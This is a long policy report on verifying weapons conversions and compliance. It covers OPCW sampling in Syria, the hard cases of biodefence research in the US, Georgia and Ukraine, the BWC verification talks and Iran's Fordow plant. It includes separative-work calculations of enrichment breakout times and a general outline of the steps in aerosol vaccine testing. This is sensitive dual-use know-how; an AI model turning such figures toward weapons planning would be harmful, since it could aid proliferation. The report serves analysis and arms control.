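Laboratories can identify traces of a chemical or organism in a sample that a visitor or camera can't detect. For samples that might support an accusation, the OPCW uses outside laboratories that have passed its proficiency tests. In 2024, for example, it sent material from an incident in Ukraine to two laboratories, which worked separately and both found the tear gas CS. The OPCW lists 30 laboratories in 25 countries that it had approved for environmental samples by the end of that year.

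Testing samples at two laboratories reduces false positives, which are results that wrongly indicate a weapons material. If a laboratory has a false positive rate of 1%, testing 1,000 clean samples would produce about ten false positives. If two laboratories make such errors independently and both must agree, the expected number falls to 0.1. But their errors are independent only if the problem arises in the laboratory. If an inspector's glove carried the chemical from one building to another, both laboratories would correctly detect it, and the conclusion about the second building would be wrong. Inspectors therefore need clean control samples and a record of everyone who handled the samples.

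More often, the difficulty is that a correct result has an innocent explanation. Anthrax bacteria, for example, live naturally in soil in many places where people keep livestock. Some tests detect genetic material without showing whether the organism is alive. Inspectors can compare samples from several rooms, look for related chemicals, identify the strain of an organism, or check whether the amount fits the owner's explanation. Even so, the VEREX experts worried that biological agents would be technically difficult to identify.

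A clean sample, like those from Al Hakam in 1991, may mean only that the host cleaned the equipment first. The chemical may also have broken down, the inspectors may have sampled the wrong drain, or their laboratories may have tested for the wrong substances.

Routine inspections seldom involve sampling. The OPCW took samples at six of the 200 industrial sites it inspected in 2024, and at none in 2021 or 2022. Visual checks and records may be enough for most chemical plants, but with so few samples, routine inspections provide little independent evidence of what a plant made.

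### The Syrian research centre

Syria's Scientific Studies and Research Centre was the main government body in the country's chemical weapons programme. In November 2016 the OPCW's Executive Council ordered inspections, with sampling, twice a year at the centre's facilities in Barzah and Jamrayah, near Damascus. Inspectors were to have access to every building and room. They had completed eleven rounds by November 2024, when a twice-yearly schedule would have produced about sixteen.

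During the third round, in November 2018, inspectors detected a chemical at Barzah that belongs to group B.04 of the treaty's Schedule 2, a broad family of phosphorus compounds. The group includes precursors and breakdown products of nerve agents, but also some substances with commercial uses, such as flame retardants. The detection was therefore a serious concern, but it did not establish whether the chemical was linked to nerve agents.

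The centre might have worked on nerve agents without declaring it, used the chemical in permitted research, or contaminated the building during earlier work. American, British and French missiles had struck Barzah in April 2018, so inspectors were examining a damaged site. Purchase records, laboratory notebooks and a credible account of where staff had used the chemical would have helped distinguish between these possibilities.

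Syria did not provide them. The OPCW reports that the two sides dealt with the matter mostly by letter. Inspectors raised it again in November 2024 but received no new technical information, so the issue was still open after six years. They also asked about a different dual-use chemical they had seen in September 2022, and again learned nothing new.

The lack of an answer counted only weakly against Syria because its government was uncooperative about many things. Regular access to every room let inspectors find the chemical but did not give them the records or honest witnesses they needed to explain it.

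Access improved quickly after Bashar al-Assad's government fell on 8 December 2024. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2025), a monthly report to its member states, describes how the interim authorities gave a team "unfettered access to locations and personnel" in March 2025. The team visited Barzah, Jamrayah and three other places near Damascus, two of which Syria had never declared. In some buildings they found abandoned notes, maps and invoices. Inspectors returned to Barzah in April.

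The OPCW found indicators of nerve agents in samples it collected that April at one location, which it did not name. According to the OPCW's August 2025 report in the same series, the new authorities did not know which parts of the programme the old government had left undeclared. The OPCW had information about more than 100 additional locations that might have been involved.

A result can depend heavily on where inspectors take a sample. At one site, samples taken from buried barrels in August 2025 contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown product. In January 2026 inspectors took four more samples from the barrels, and laboratories found a second agent. OPCW's May 2026 report shows that both sets of results took four to five months to reach the Syrian authorities, which would give an owner with something to hide plenty of time to conceal it.

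Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. The same report says that 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared from a location in the Aleppo area, and that the Syrian army had opened an investigation. In May 2026, the inspectors found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, along with chemicals, equipment and thousands of pages of documents. Syria's own count was 54 aerial bombs and 25 surface-to-surface munitions. It also announced the arrest of 18 people, including former experts from the research centre, according to Karabacak (2026), in *Syria says Assad-era chemical weapons remnants found*.

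Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy* reports that Syria declared another production facility in June. The OPCW had verified the destruction of every facility on Syria's earlier list, but sampling at those sites could not have revealed a facility missing from the list.

In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, which Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) describes as the first such effort since 2014. The bombs were unfilled, according to Defence24, so their destruction removed delivery equipment but no chemical agent. The OPCW had restored Syria's voting rights in July, citing a "significant change in circumstances" (Euronews, *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria’s voting rights*, 2026). It had not yet accepted Syria's declaration as complete, and 19 of the 26 issues it had raised since 2014 were still open in May.

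These discoveries strongly support the OPCW's long-standing suspicion that Syria had hidden parts of its programme. They also make an innocent explanation for the chemical at Barzah somewhat less likely, since the government that ran the research centre also concealed munitions elsewhere. But they do not show who used the chemical there, when or why.

By November 2026 Syria had given the OPCW more than 100,000 pages of documents, Syrian minister Raed al-Saleh said in a speech reported by Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus's Role in Disposing of the Legacy of Assad's Programme* (2026, in Arabic). Early that month inspectors also identified equipment probably connected with making or using chemical weapons. If the documents include the centre's purchase orders and laboratory notebooks, inspectors can compare them with the 2018 sample and ask the people who worked there about any gaps.

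## Telling defensive research from weapons research

Al Hakam was supposedly a feed plant, which would not have needed the tonnes of growth medium its owners bought, so inspectors could ask what it was for. A biodefence laboratory is harder to question because its owner can admit to having anthrax, sealed rooms, an aerosol chamber and guards, all of which defensive research on anthrax could require.

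### What the treaty permits

The BWC has an exception for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes." When the United States ratified the treaty, its officials explained that "prophylactic" covers medical work such as vaccines and diagnosis, while "protective" covers masks, air filters, detectors and decontamination. Neither purpose includes keeping agents for deterrence or retaliation.

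Article I bans development without a peaceful justification, but it does not mention research or define where research ends and development begins. Its ban on weapons and delivery equipment designed for hostile use is stricter in that it has no exception for protective work.

Defensive and offensive work look most alike at the start. To test a vaccine against inhaled anthrax, researchers collect strains, grow them, turn them into an aerosol and find out what dose kills unvaccinated animals. A weapons designer would want the same results. The work differs later, when a weapons programme produces agent in bulk, makes it survive storage, loads it into munitions and trains troops to use them.

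Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* that this overlap has led some experts to conclude that true verification may be impossible. That conclusion is reasonable for a single visit to a small research laboratory, but it is too strong for a whole weapons programme, because vaccine research does not need filled bombs like those Iraq eventually admitted to.

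### Separating tests and where they fail

Quantity is the easiest to apply of the several tests that specialists have proposed for telling the two kinds of work apart. If a laboratory uses a tenth of a gram of dried agent in each animal trial and runs 20 trials a year, it needs 2 grams a year. A stock of 200 grams would last a century, and its owner would have to explain it. But a small stock proves little, because living agents can be regrown, and it can also be dangerous. The anthrax letters of 2001 contained a few grams of powder and killed five people. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the US Army's biodefence institute had sent them, although a National Academy of Sciences panel later found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from.

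Another test is whether the laboratory creates new threats to study them. Defenders may want to know whether a modified germ would defeat their vaccine, but to find out they have to make the germ, and a rival who hears of it may do the same. This test would have missed Iraq's weapons program, which relied on agents found in nature. It would also cast suspicion on some civilian science. In 2011 two research teams with American public health funding announced that they had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets. They wanted to understand how a pandemic might start.

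Work on ways to deliver an agent is probably the best warning sign, since developing vaccines doesn't require bombs. But people who design detectors need to know how an agent spreads through the air, and they may want to test a copy of an enemy's weapon. The Soviets scripted this kind of explanation for the explosive chamber at Obolensk.

Secrecy is weaker evidence because governments doing only defensive research also have secrets. A list of diseases for which soldiers have no vaccine, for example, would help an enemy. It is more useful to ask what the government is hiding. A government can declare that a project exists, who runs it and which agents it uses without publishing the results, so an undeclared project is more worrying than a classified report from a declared one.

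Civilian oversight helps only if the overseers know about every project and can stop any of them. Biopreparat was officially civilian, but the Soviet defence ministry funded it.

Many legitimate laboratories publish little, and open publication does not rule out weapons work. In a 1997 issue of the journal *Vaccine*, scientists at Obolensk described how they had genetically modified anthrax bacteria. The altered strain overcame the standard Russian vaccine in hamsters. They presented the work as research towards a better vaccine, which it may have been, but readers could not tell from the paper whether the institute also wanted the strain for something else.

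Inspectors can learn more by asking what protective decision an experiment was supposed to inform. If researchers tested a vaccine against a new strain, someone should have used the result to decide whether to change the vaccine, and letters and budgets should record that decision. An owner can fairly easily invent a defensive reason for one experiment, but it is harder to fake records of ten years of decisions by the army's doctors and mask suppliers.

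### The United States after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and limited the American programme to defensive research. He extended the ban to toxins the following February. No treaty required him to do this, and no foreign inspectors checked that the programme complied.

Nixon's written directive made an exception for research into those "offensive aspects" of biological agents that the government needed to understand to decide what defences it required. Supporters can say that nobody can design a mask without knowing what it must stop. But the exception has no obvious limit, because almost any feature of a weapon could affect the defence against it.

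Between 1971 and 1973 the United States destroyed its stocks of biological weapons. The production plant at Pine Bluff in Arkansas became a civilian toxicology centre under the Food and Drug Administration. At Fort Detrick in Maryland, which had been the centre of weapons research, the National Cancer Institute took over some of the buildings. The Army kept a medical institute on the same base for defensive work on vaccines and treatments, often for the diseases the weapons scientists had studied. Soviet visitors who saw both sites in 1991 disagreed about what they had seen.

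The conversion had at least one serious lapse. In 1975 a Senate inquiry learned that the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin and a small amount of cobra venom after Nixon ordered such stocks destroyed. This was far too little for a battlefield weapon but enough to kill many people. A president can sincerely end a programme while one of his agencies keeps part of it. The toxin was in a CIA laboratory in Washington, so a foreign inspector at Fort Detrick or Pine Bluff would not have found it.

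No public evidence has emerged that the United States resumed producing biological weapons, but it is harder to tell how far its defensive research went.

### The projects reported in September 2001

On 4 September 2001 the New York Times described three secret American projects. None had appeared in the declarations the United States submits each year under the Biological Weapons Convention.

| Project | Agency | What it involved | Defensive reason | Main objection |
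|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear Vision | CIA | Building and testing copies of a Soviet germ bomblet, without live agent | To learn how well the bomblet would spread germs | The treaty's ban on weapons has no exception for defence |
| Bacchus | A Pentagon agency | Building a small germ plant in Nevada from commercial equipment and making harmless bacteria | To see whether terrorists could do this unnoticed | It was a working production plant that nobody declared |
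| Jefferson | Defense Intelligence Agency | Planning to recreate the modified anthrax from Obolensk | To test the American vaccine against it | It would create another source of a dangerous strain |

The U.S. government said all three projects were defensive and legal. Officials pointed out that the first two used harmless substitutes and that the bomblets lacked a fuse and other parts of a working weapon. The Pentagon had asked Russia for a sample of the modified anthrax but had not received one, so the only way left to test the vaccine was to make the strain.

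Some lawyers and former officials thought the bomblet broke the treaty whatever its purpose. Other critics accepted that the work might be legal but said the US government would have treated the same projects in Iran or Iraq as evidence of a weapons programme.

The legal case against Bacchus and Jefferson is fairly weak, because the treaty permits small amounts of agents for protective purposes. The bomblet's legality is less clear. The treaty bans weapons "designed to use" agents for hostile purposes, and the CIA could argue that it had designed a test device. But Soviet engineers designed the original as a weapon, and if copying a weapon for study is always legal, another state could build many prototypes before anyone could object.

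The complaint about double standards is stronger. Outsiders could not see the intentions of the people running these projects, only that a state had built a production plant and tested bomblets without declaring either. Civilian oversight was also weak. Former Clinton officials told the Times that coordination was so poor that the White House had not known the full extent of the work.

Bush administration officials told the newspaper that the need to keep such projects secret was a significant reason for rejecting the draft BWC protocol that July. The protocol would have created an inspection system, which might have helped the United States justify the same projects.

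The argument resumed in 2004, when an official of a planned American biodefence centre gave a presentation on its future tasks, which included growing, modifying, storing, packaging and dispersing agents to assess threats. Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel warned that this work could amount to prohibited development. Their objection carried some weight because Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, and Spertzel had led UNSCOM's biological inspections.

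### Georgia: an accusation and a visit

Other states sometimes reject a claim that a laboratory's work is peaceful, even when the claim is probably true. The United States spent years helping former Soviet republics secure old collections of pathogens and improve their disease laboratories. The Pentagon paid for much of this work because it grew out of a programme to dismantle Soviet weapons. Russia has accused several of these laboratories of weapons work.

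The best-known target of weapons accusations in Georgia is the Lugar Center in Tbilisi, a public health laboratory that the United States built and Georgia runs. In September 2018 Igor Giorgadze, a former Georgian security minister living in Russia, released many documents about it. The Russian defence ministry then said that 73 people had died in drug trials there and suggested that the trials might have been a cover for testing a weapon.

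Georgia replied that the patients had been part of a national programme to treat hepatitis C, which can destroy the liver. The number of deaths means little without knowing how many patients were treated and how ill they were. If a programme treated 5,000 people with advanced liver disease, and 2% of such patients would die within a year anyway, about 100 deaths would be normal, and 73 would be no reason to suspect poisoning. To test the accusation properly, investigators would have needed the patients' records and a comparison with similar patients elsewhere.

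That November, Georgia invited foreign experts to the centre, and 22 people from 17 countries came for two days. They toured the site, looked at documents and questioned staff. They reported seeing nothing out of the ordinary for a legitimate laboratory of its type. Georgia had also invited Russia, which did not take part.

The visit provided useful evidence about the building and its work at the time. The visitors would probably have noticed a large production line or a room that the staff could not explain. They were much less able to rule out a small secret experiment in an earlier year, and the host had had two months since the accusation to prepare. Their report could reassure undecided governments, but Russia did not accept it.

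### Ukraine: documents without a weapon

Russia made similar accusations about Ukraine after invading it in February 2022. The Pentagon said it had spent about $200 million since 2005 supporting 46 Ukrainian laboratories, health facilities and diagnostic sites.

Russia published contracts, project descriptions and lists of cultures that Ukrainian laboratories had destroyed at the start of the invasion. The documents supported the claim that the Pentagon had funded research on dangerous pathogens, including diseases carried by bats and birds, and the United States did not deny funding such work. But the accusation that this was weapons research relied on treating ordinary features of disease research as suspicious. Ukraine, for example, has good reason to study bird flu because it lies on a bird migration route.

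The destruction of the cultures also did little to show whether the research was peaceful. A laboratory might destroy cultures to hide weapons work before enemy troops arrived, or to keep pathogens from escaping if a shell hit a freezer. The World Health Organization said that it had advised Ukraine to destroy high-threat pathogens to prevent spills.

Russia's evidence about delivery was even weaker. Russia cited an American patent for releasing mosquitoes from a drone, and a letter in which a Ukrainian company asked a Turkish manufacturer about drones with spraying equipment. Neither document linked a drone to a biological agent. Russian troops held Kherson, where the American programme had equipped a diagnostic laboratory, from March to November 2022, but Russia presented no munition, production line or suspicious stock of agent from there.

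The United States and Ukraine could point to written agreements, published studies and a plausible public health purpose. Their evidence was better than Russia's, but much of it came from the accused governments, and no international team inspected the Ukrainian laboratories to check the allegations. The UN said in March 2022 that it had no information about a breach, but it also had no mandate to investigate, so its statement was weaker than a finding of innocence.

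Russia then used both of the treaty's procedures for complaints. Under Article V, it called a consultative meeting of members, which took place in Geneva in September 2022. The only earlier meeting of this kind was in 1997, when Cuba accused the United States of spreading a crop pest. The Americans and Ukrainians answered Russia's questions, and most governments that spoke did not support the accusation. The members reached no consensus.

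Russia next became the first state to lodge a complaint with the Security Council under Article VI. It proposed an investigating commission of all 15 Council members, including Russia itself and one of the accused. On 2 November only Russia and China voted for the proposal. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten abstained. The resolution needed nine votes, so it would have failed even without a veto.

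The vote measured political support and was not a review of the evidence. China told a UN committee in 2023 that Washington had still given no meaningful clarification of its military biological activities, according to a UN meeting summary. The Russian newspaper Kommersant reports that deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov has also complained of receiving no answers. Russia did receive answers in 2022, though it may find them inadequate.

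The dispute revived in 2026, when Tulsi Gabbard, the departing US director of national intelligence, released material on American funding of foreign laboratories. Últimas Noticias' *Demuestran que el Pentágono respaldó el desarrollo de armas biológicas en Ucrania*, a Venezuelan newspaper article sympathetic to Russia, says that her office was looking at more than 120 laboratories, over 40 of them in Ukraine, and that she warned of limited supervision. The Russian outlet Life.ru reports that Russian diplomat Konstantin Vorontsov cited her statements at the UN General Assembly that autumn.

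These figures added little to the case for a weapons programme, since the Pentagon had already acknowledged 46 sites in Ukraine. Poor supervision of dangerous research would be a serious safety problem and would make it harder for Washington to be sure what every laboratory did, but it would not show that any of them was developing a weapon.

### Declarations and peer review

BWC members can volunteer information about their biodefence programmes on the same annual forms that cover past weapons work. Only about half submit the forms in a typical year, and INSS's *Biotechnologies and the Treaty Gap* notes that the quality of the forms varies. The Soviet Union began submitting forms in 1987 while its weapons programme was running, and the American forms omitted the three projects reported in 2001.

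The forms are still useful because they commit a government to a list of its biodefence laboratories. If another state later learns of one that is not on the list, it can ask why. When a government has declared the same site for twenty years, with a plausible budget and staff, outsiders can also compare those declarations with its publications and purchases. But the treaty does not assign anyone to make that comparison.

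Russia wants the forms to cover military laboratories overseas, according to Richard Guthrie's daily reports, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026). The proposal serves Russia's campaign against the United States, but it is reasonable. If countries had declared who funds and staffs such laboratories and which agents they hold, the arguments over Georgia and Ukraine would have been easier to check.

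In a peer review, a state invites experts from other countries to examine how it carries out the treaty. France tried the method in 2013, and Germany opened its military microbiology institute to foreign visitors in 2016. Some visits are more like briefings. The Simons Center's *Partnerships essential to bio threat prevention* describes a 2012 tour on which foreign ambassadors heard how American biodefence agencies work together.

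The host of a voluntary visit chooses the site, the date and usually the guests. A state with something to hide can decline to take part, or it can show visitors a different building. The visits therefore provide little protection against a state determined to cheat, and a successful visit should not count as an inspection. Visits may be more valuable for learning what normal biodefence work looks like. An expert who has seen many military laboratories can better judge whether another one needs its large fermenter.

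Hosts could make the visits more convincing by letting a critical government nominate some of the experts and choose at short notice which buildings they see. They could also invite the same team back a year later. A government making an accusation in bad faith would still reject the result, but it would find it harder to persuade others that the host had staged the visit.

### The verification talks in late 2026

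In 2022 BWC members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty, with verification on its agenda for the first time in two decades. The group was supposed to finish its report in December 2025, but the session ended with delegates just starting page 21 of a 29-page draft, according to CBW Events (2025).

Delegates came closer to agreement in August 2026. CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that they had agreed 93.5% of their report's text, either formally or in informal talks. They had formally agreed almost all the passages on what future verification discussions might cover. But any state can withdraw its agreement to a passage until the whole report is settled, and the remaining disputes included some of the hardest, such as controls on exports of biological technology.

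The draft would not create an inspectorate. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) reports that the version discussed in December 2025 proposed another working group, which would develop measures to check compliance and might make some of them legally binding. In August 2026 the United States was still questioning the words "legally binding". It had explained its objection in an earlier statement, arguing that a binding system must give reasonable confidence that states are keeping their core commitments and that the protocol negotiated in the 1990s would not have done so.

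This standard is sensible for a system that claims to certify compliance, but it is too demanding if the alternative is no system, because even modest inspection rights could help states resolve particular doubts. Iran and Russia have also caused delay by objecting repeatedly in recent sessions, and in December 2025 Russia blocked the agenda of the annual meeting that was supposed to act on the report.

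The working group has five days left, from 7 to 11 December 2026, and decides by consensus. A review conference will consider the group's report in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, said in August that he was optimistic but that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Even if the talks succeed, states will have to negotiate the verification measures.

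### The American proposal for AI verification

President Donald Trump surprised the other members in September 2025 by telling the UN General Assembly that the United States would enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". Fluegel reports that Russia called the idea "brilliant". The White House did not publish a plan.

The proposal soon became less specific. That October, the United States (2025) told a UN committee about a "suite" of modern tools for enforcement, verification and implementation. It submitted no working paper to the December talks and held a lunchtime event instead. The event's flyer, *Modern Tools for Modern Threats* (United States, 2025), listed "What exactly is AI?" among the questions for discussion.

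At the event, Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's under secretary for arms control, suggested that AI could help states fill in their declarations, flag worrying research, watch supply chains and screen orders for synthetic DNA. The Trench notes that he mentioned verification again only in his final paragraph, without connecting it to AI.

The United States returned to the subject in Geneva on 19 August 2026, at an event with Germany called "Strengthening BWC Implementation with AI Tools". According to the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, the event would discuss practical near-term uses, with other possibilities to follow once models are "more mature" and more data is available. Nearly a year after the speech, there was no public design for a verification system, and the American effort had shifted towards helping states carry out the treaty.

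AI could still help inspectors by comparing thousands of declarations, scientific papers and purchase records. It could flag, for example, that a laboratory had bought far more growth medium than its reported work required. But the BWC gives nobody a right to collect the private records this would need, and a secret laboratory would keep its most revealing purchases out of them. At a declared biodefence laboratory, inspectors using AI would still have trouble telling defensive research from weapons research, because an aerosol experiment may leave the same records whether its results will go to a vaccine team or a weapons team.

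## Measuring the capability that remains

Inspectors don't need to know why a laboratory runs its experiments to estimate how quickly it could make a weapon, so capability is easier to judge than purpose. A conversion should reduce that capability, but whether it does depends on what the owner removes and what it holds at other sites.

### The slowest part sets the time

Residual capability has six parts, and conversion affects some much more than others.

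| Part | What inspectors look at | What conversion usually does to it |
|---|---|---|
| Building | Depth, containment, power, waste treatment | Little, unless the owner demolishes it |
| Equipment | How many machines there are, what they can produce, whether they are connected | Removes or disconnects some |
| Material | Stocks of uranium, precursors or seed cultures, including stocks elsewhere | Often moves it to another site |
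| Knowledge | Drawings, procedures, test results | Little, because copies are easy to hide |
| People | Who has done the work, and how recently | Gives them other jobs |
| Suppliers | Who could replace lost items, and how fast | Nothing |

Reconstitution time is the time from the owner's decision to resume weapons work until the site has produced a stated amount of agent. The amount matters because a plant might make enough for one bomb in a month but need two years to make enough for an arsenal.

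The time an owner needs to resume weapons production is less than the sum of the times for each task, because the owner can work on several at once. Suppose an owner would need 2 months to refit the building, 12 months to replace the equipment and 9 months to reassemble the staff, followed by 3 months of production. The total is 15 months, because replacing the equipment takes 12 months and the other preparations finish sooner. If inspectors make the owner strip the building so thoroughly that refitting it takes 8 months, the total is still 15 months. If they instead add 6 months to the time needed to replace the equipment, the total rises to 21 months.

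An estimate of how long the laboratory would need to resume weapons work is useful mainly when compared with the time other governments need to notice and respond. Six months is ample warning if inspectors visit every week, but very little if they visit once a year.

Soviet planners wanted short reconstitution times. According to NTI, they had extensive plans for switching civilian plants to biological weapons production. In 2005 the State Department was still worried that Russian dual-use sites had kept this capacity.

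### What the 2015 deal left at Fordow

Fordow was one of the hardest subjects in the talks that led to the 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six powers. The plant lies about 80 metres underground near the city of Qom. Iran designed it for almost 3,000 centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas to concentrate the uranium-235. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant* cites an estimate that they would need 90 years to make one year's fuel for a standard power reactor. *The JCPOA and the Role of Scientists*, a 2025 conference presentation by the Russian nuclear policy analyst Khlopkov, cites estimates that the same centrifuges could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb in one to four years.

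Iran had invested too much in Fordow to give it up easily. Western governments would not accept any enrichment there, even for research, because the plant was harder to bomb than the main one at Natanz. Khlopkov traces the compromise to a plant in Zelenogorsk, Siberia, which enriches uranium with centrifuges and has also made stable isotopes since 1971. These non-radioactive forms of elements are used in medicine and industry, so making them would give Iran a civilian reason to keep centrifuges at Fordow.

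Iran agreed to turn the site into a "nuclear, physics, and technology centre". EEAS's *Annex 1 nuclear related commitments*, the deal's technical text, let it keep 1,044 IR-1 centrifuges, its oldest model, in one of the plant's two halls. They stood in six cascades, groups of centrifuges joined by pipes so that each stage enriches the gas further:

- Two cascades, with 348 machines, would make stable isotopes. They had never held uranium gas. Iran had to disconnect them from the uranium feed line and put most of their pipework in storage, which was also at Fordow.
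- Four cascades, with 696 machines, would end up idle but fully installed. Iran had to remove only the pipes that could link one cascade to another. It could use these machines as spares for the isotope work.

Iran also had to strip the other hall, down to the blocks the centrifuges stood on, and store the equipment at Natanz under IAEA monitoring. For 15 years it could not enrich uranium at Fordow or keep any nuclear material there, and inspectors could visit every day. Iran could keep all its centrifuges, in place or in storage, whereas Libya had to destroy its specialised equipment at Rabta.

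### Had Iran converted anything?

Critics of the deal argued in 2019 that Iran had converted very little. Two-thirds of the centrifuges still installed at Fordow had no civilian use, and work on the other third was slow. In April 2016 Russia's envoy in Vienna told TASS that the isotope centre would take about two years. In September 2020 Ali Akbar Salehi, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, said that Iran was enriching tellurium and xenon "on a pilot basis" and was just starting to build a new laboratory complex, according to IRNA's *AEOI Chief* (2020).

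The deal's defenders replied that inspectors had verified the agreed limits. In January 2016 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had stopped enriching at Fordow, removed the nuclear material and kept no more than 1,044 centrifuges there. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019) added that the IAEA would almost certainly detect an attempt to make bomb material at known sites, and that Iran would probably use secret sites instead.

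The IAEA had shown that Iran was keeping to the limits, but this gave little indication of how fast Iran could abandon them. When the terms were still in outline, JINSA, an American security think tank, had noted that inspectors would need to confirm continuously that Iran did not reconnect the remaining machines. In practice, Fordow was a mothballed enrichment plant with a small isotope project, so the critics were right that "conversion" overstated the change. But besides converting Fordow, the deal limited the uranium that Iran could feed into the machines.

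### The same machines with different uranium

The effort of enrichment is measured in separative work units (SWU). To find how many units a job takes, analysts first give uranium at each concentration *x* of uranium-235 a value:

V(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln(*x* / (1 − *x*))

They then subtract the value of what goes in from the value of what comes out:

SWU = *P* V(*p*) + *W* V(*w*) − *F* V(*f*)

*P*, *W* and *F* are the kilograms of product, waste and feed, and *p*, *w* and *f* are their concentrations.

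The IAEA's benchmark for one bomb is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or about 27.8 kg of uranium at 90%. Assume that an IR-1 does 0.9 units of work a year, so that 1,044 of them do about 940. The time they need depends heavily on the starting material:

| Feed | Uranium-235 left in the waste (assumed) | Feed needed | Separative work | Time for 1,044 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium, 0.711% | 0.3% | 6,060 kg | 5,360 units | 5.7 years |
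| Enriched to 5% | 0.711% | 580 kg | 1,200 units | 15 months |
| Enriched to 20% | 5% | 160 kg | 260 units | 3.3 months |
| Enriched to 60% | 20% | 49 kg | 62 units | 24 days |

The last step of enrichment is short because most of the uranium-238 is already gone. Natural uranium has about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. Uranium enriched to 5% has 19, and uranium enriched to 60% has less than one.

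These times are optimistic for the owner because they assume that the cascades run efficiently at every concentration, although Iran might have to rearrange the pipes first. They also leave out the time engineers would need to turn the weapons-grade uranium gas into metal and build a weapon.

Under the deal, Iran could hold only 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%. That contains about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the amount needed for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. Using the 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges allowed at Natanz and those at Fordow, it would have needed about a year to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, the warning time American officials said they wanted.

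Changes elsewhere could therefore cut Fordow's reconstitution time from years to weeks without any change to the centrifuges there. They could also make a sensible inspection schedule inadequate. The IAEA's guidelines call for monthly checks on highly enriched uranium, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If 60% uranium were available, the 1,044 old centrifuges could enrich enough for a bomb between two visits.

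### From idle cascades to 60%

The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions. On 5 November 2019 President Hassan Rouhani announced that Iran would feed uranium gas into the centrifuges at Fordow, and within a week the centrifuges were enriching uranium. The next month Russia's nuclear fuel company suspended its work on the isotope project, saying it could not make stable isotopes in the same room as enriched uranium.

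The restart is rare direct evidence of how quickly an owner can reverse a conversion. Fordow resumed enrichment within days, though at that point it would still have needed years to produce enough enriched uranium for a bomb by itself. The deal's inspectors had daily access and saw the change as it happened. But detecting it did not stop Iran, and the governments that might have responded were already divided over the American withdrawal.

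Iran then improved the feed material and the centrifuges at Fordow. It began enriching to 20% there in January 2021 and to 60% in November 2022. IAEA reports from early 2021, cited by the Arms Control Association, describe a plan to install up to eight cascades of the IR-6, a much more productive centrifuge. On an unannounced visit in early 2023, inspectors found that Iran had made an undeclared change to how it produced highly enriched uranium at Fordow. They also found uranium particles enriched to 83.7%, which Iran attributed to unintended fluctuations.

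Khlopkov reports that by May 2025, all six IR-1 cascades and seven of the ten IR-6 cascades were operating. The 16 cascades filled every place in the original design. Iran had stripped the hall under the deal and then refilled it with better machines. Removing the old machines had delayed a restart, but it left in place the most valuable part of Fordow, a protected space deep in a mountain.

Estimates for the whole country show how much the warning time had shrunk. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (2024) estimates that all of Iran's centrifuges together could make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about five and a half months from natural uranium, or about a month and a half from uranium enriched to less than 5%. Starting from Iran's stock of 60% enriched uranium would have been much faster.

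### After the strikes

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States bombed three of them, including Fordow, on 22 June. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors by the end of the month. Israel and the United States began attacking again on 28 February 2026.

The strikes badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants. In October 2026, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council that the agency had seen no activity to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025 (NDTV, *Iran Has Not Reconstructed Bombed Nuclear Sites*, 2026). Inspectors had noticed some activity at Fordow early in the year but could not tell its purpose without going there (PBS, *UN nuclear watchdog says its unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*). Grossi also said in his October speech that nothing can replace access (Europa Press, *El OIEA no ve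 indicios de que Irán haya reconstruido todavía*, 2026).

This is good evidence of a long reconstitution time as far as Fordow is concerned, but Iran's capability also depends on three things that inspectors can no longer measure.

One remaining capability is Iran's enriched uranium. The IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg enriched to 60% when the 2025 strikes began, and according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, the stock probably survived. At 49 kg per bomb, it would be enough for nine bombs, close to IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi's figure of as many as ten. In its June 2026 report, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, the IAEA could not give the stock's current size or location. Satellite images had shown regular traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of it.

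Iran's remaining capability also depends on its supply of centrifuges. Since February 2021, inspectors have had no access to the workshops that make and assemble them, so they do not know how many Iran has. Because Iran makes its own centrifuges, watching foreign suppliers reveals much less than it did in Libya.

The third is where Iran could install them. On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day. The agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it holds uranium, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant* (2026). Iran is also building quickly at another underground site. The Institute for Science and International Security says the site's purpose is unclear and a nuclear one "cannot be ruled out", according to The Times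 of Israel's *Iran said racing to build underground facility between key nuclear sites* (2026).

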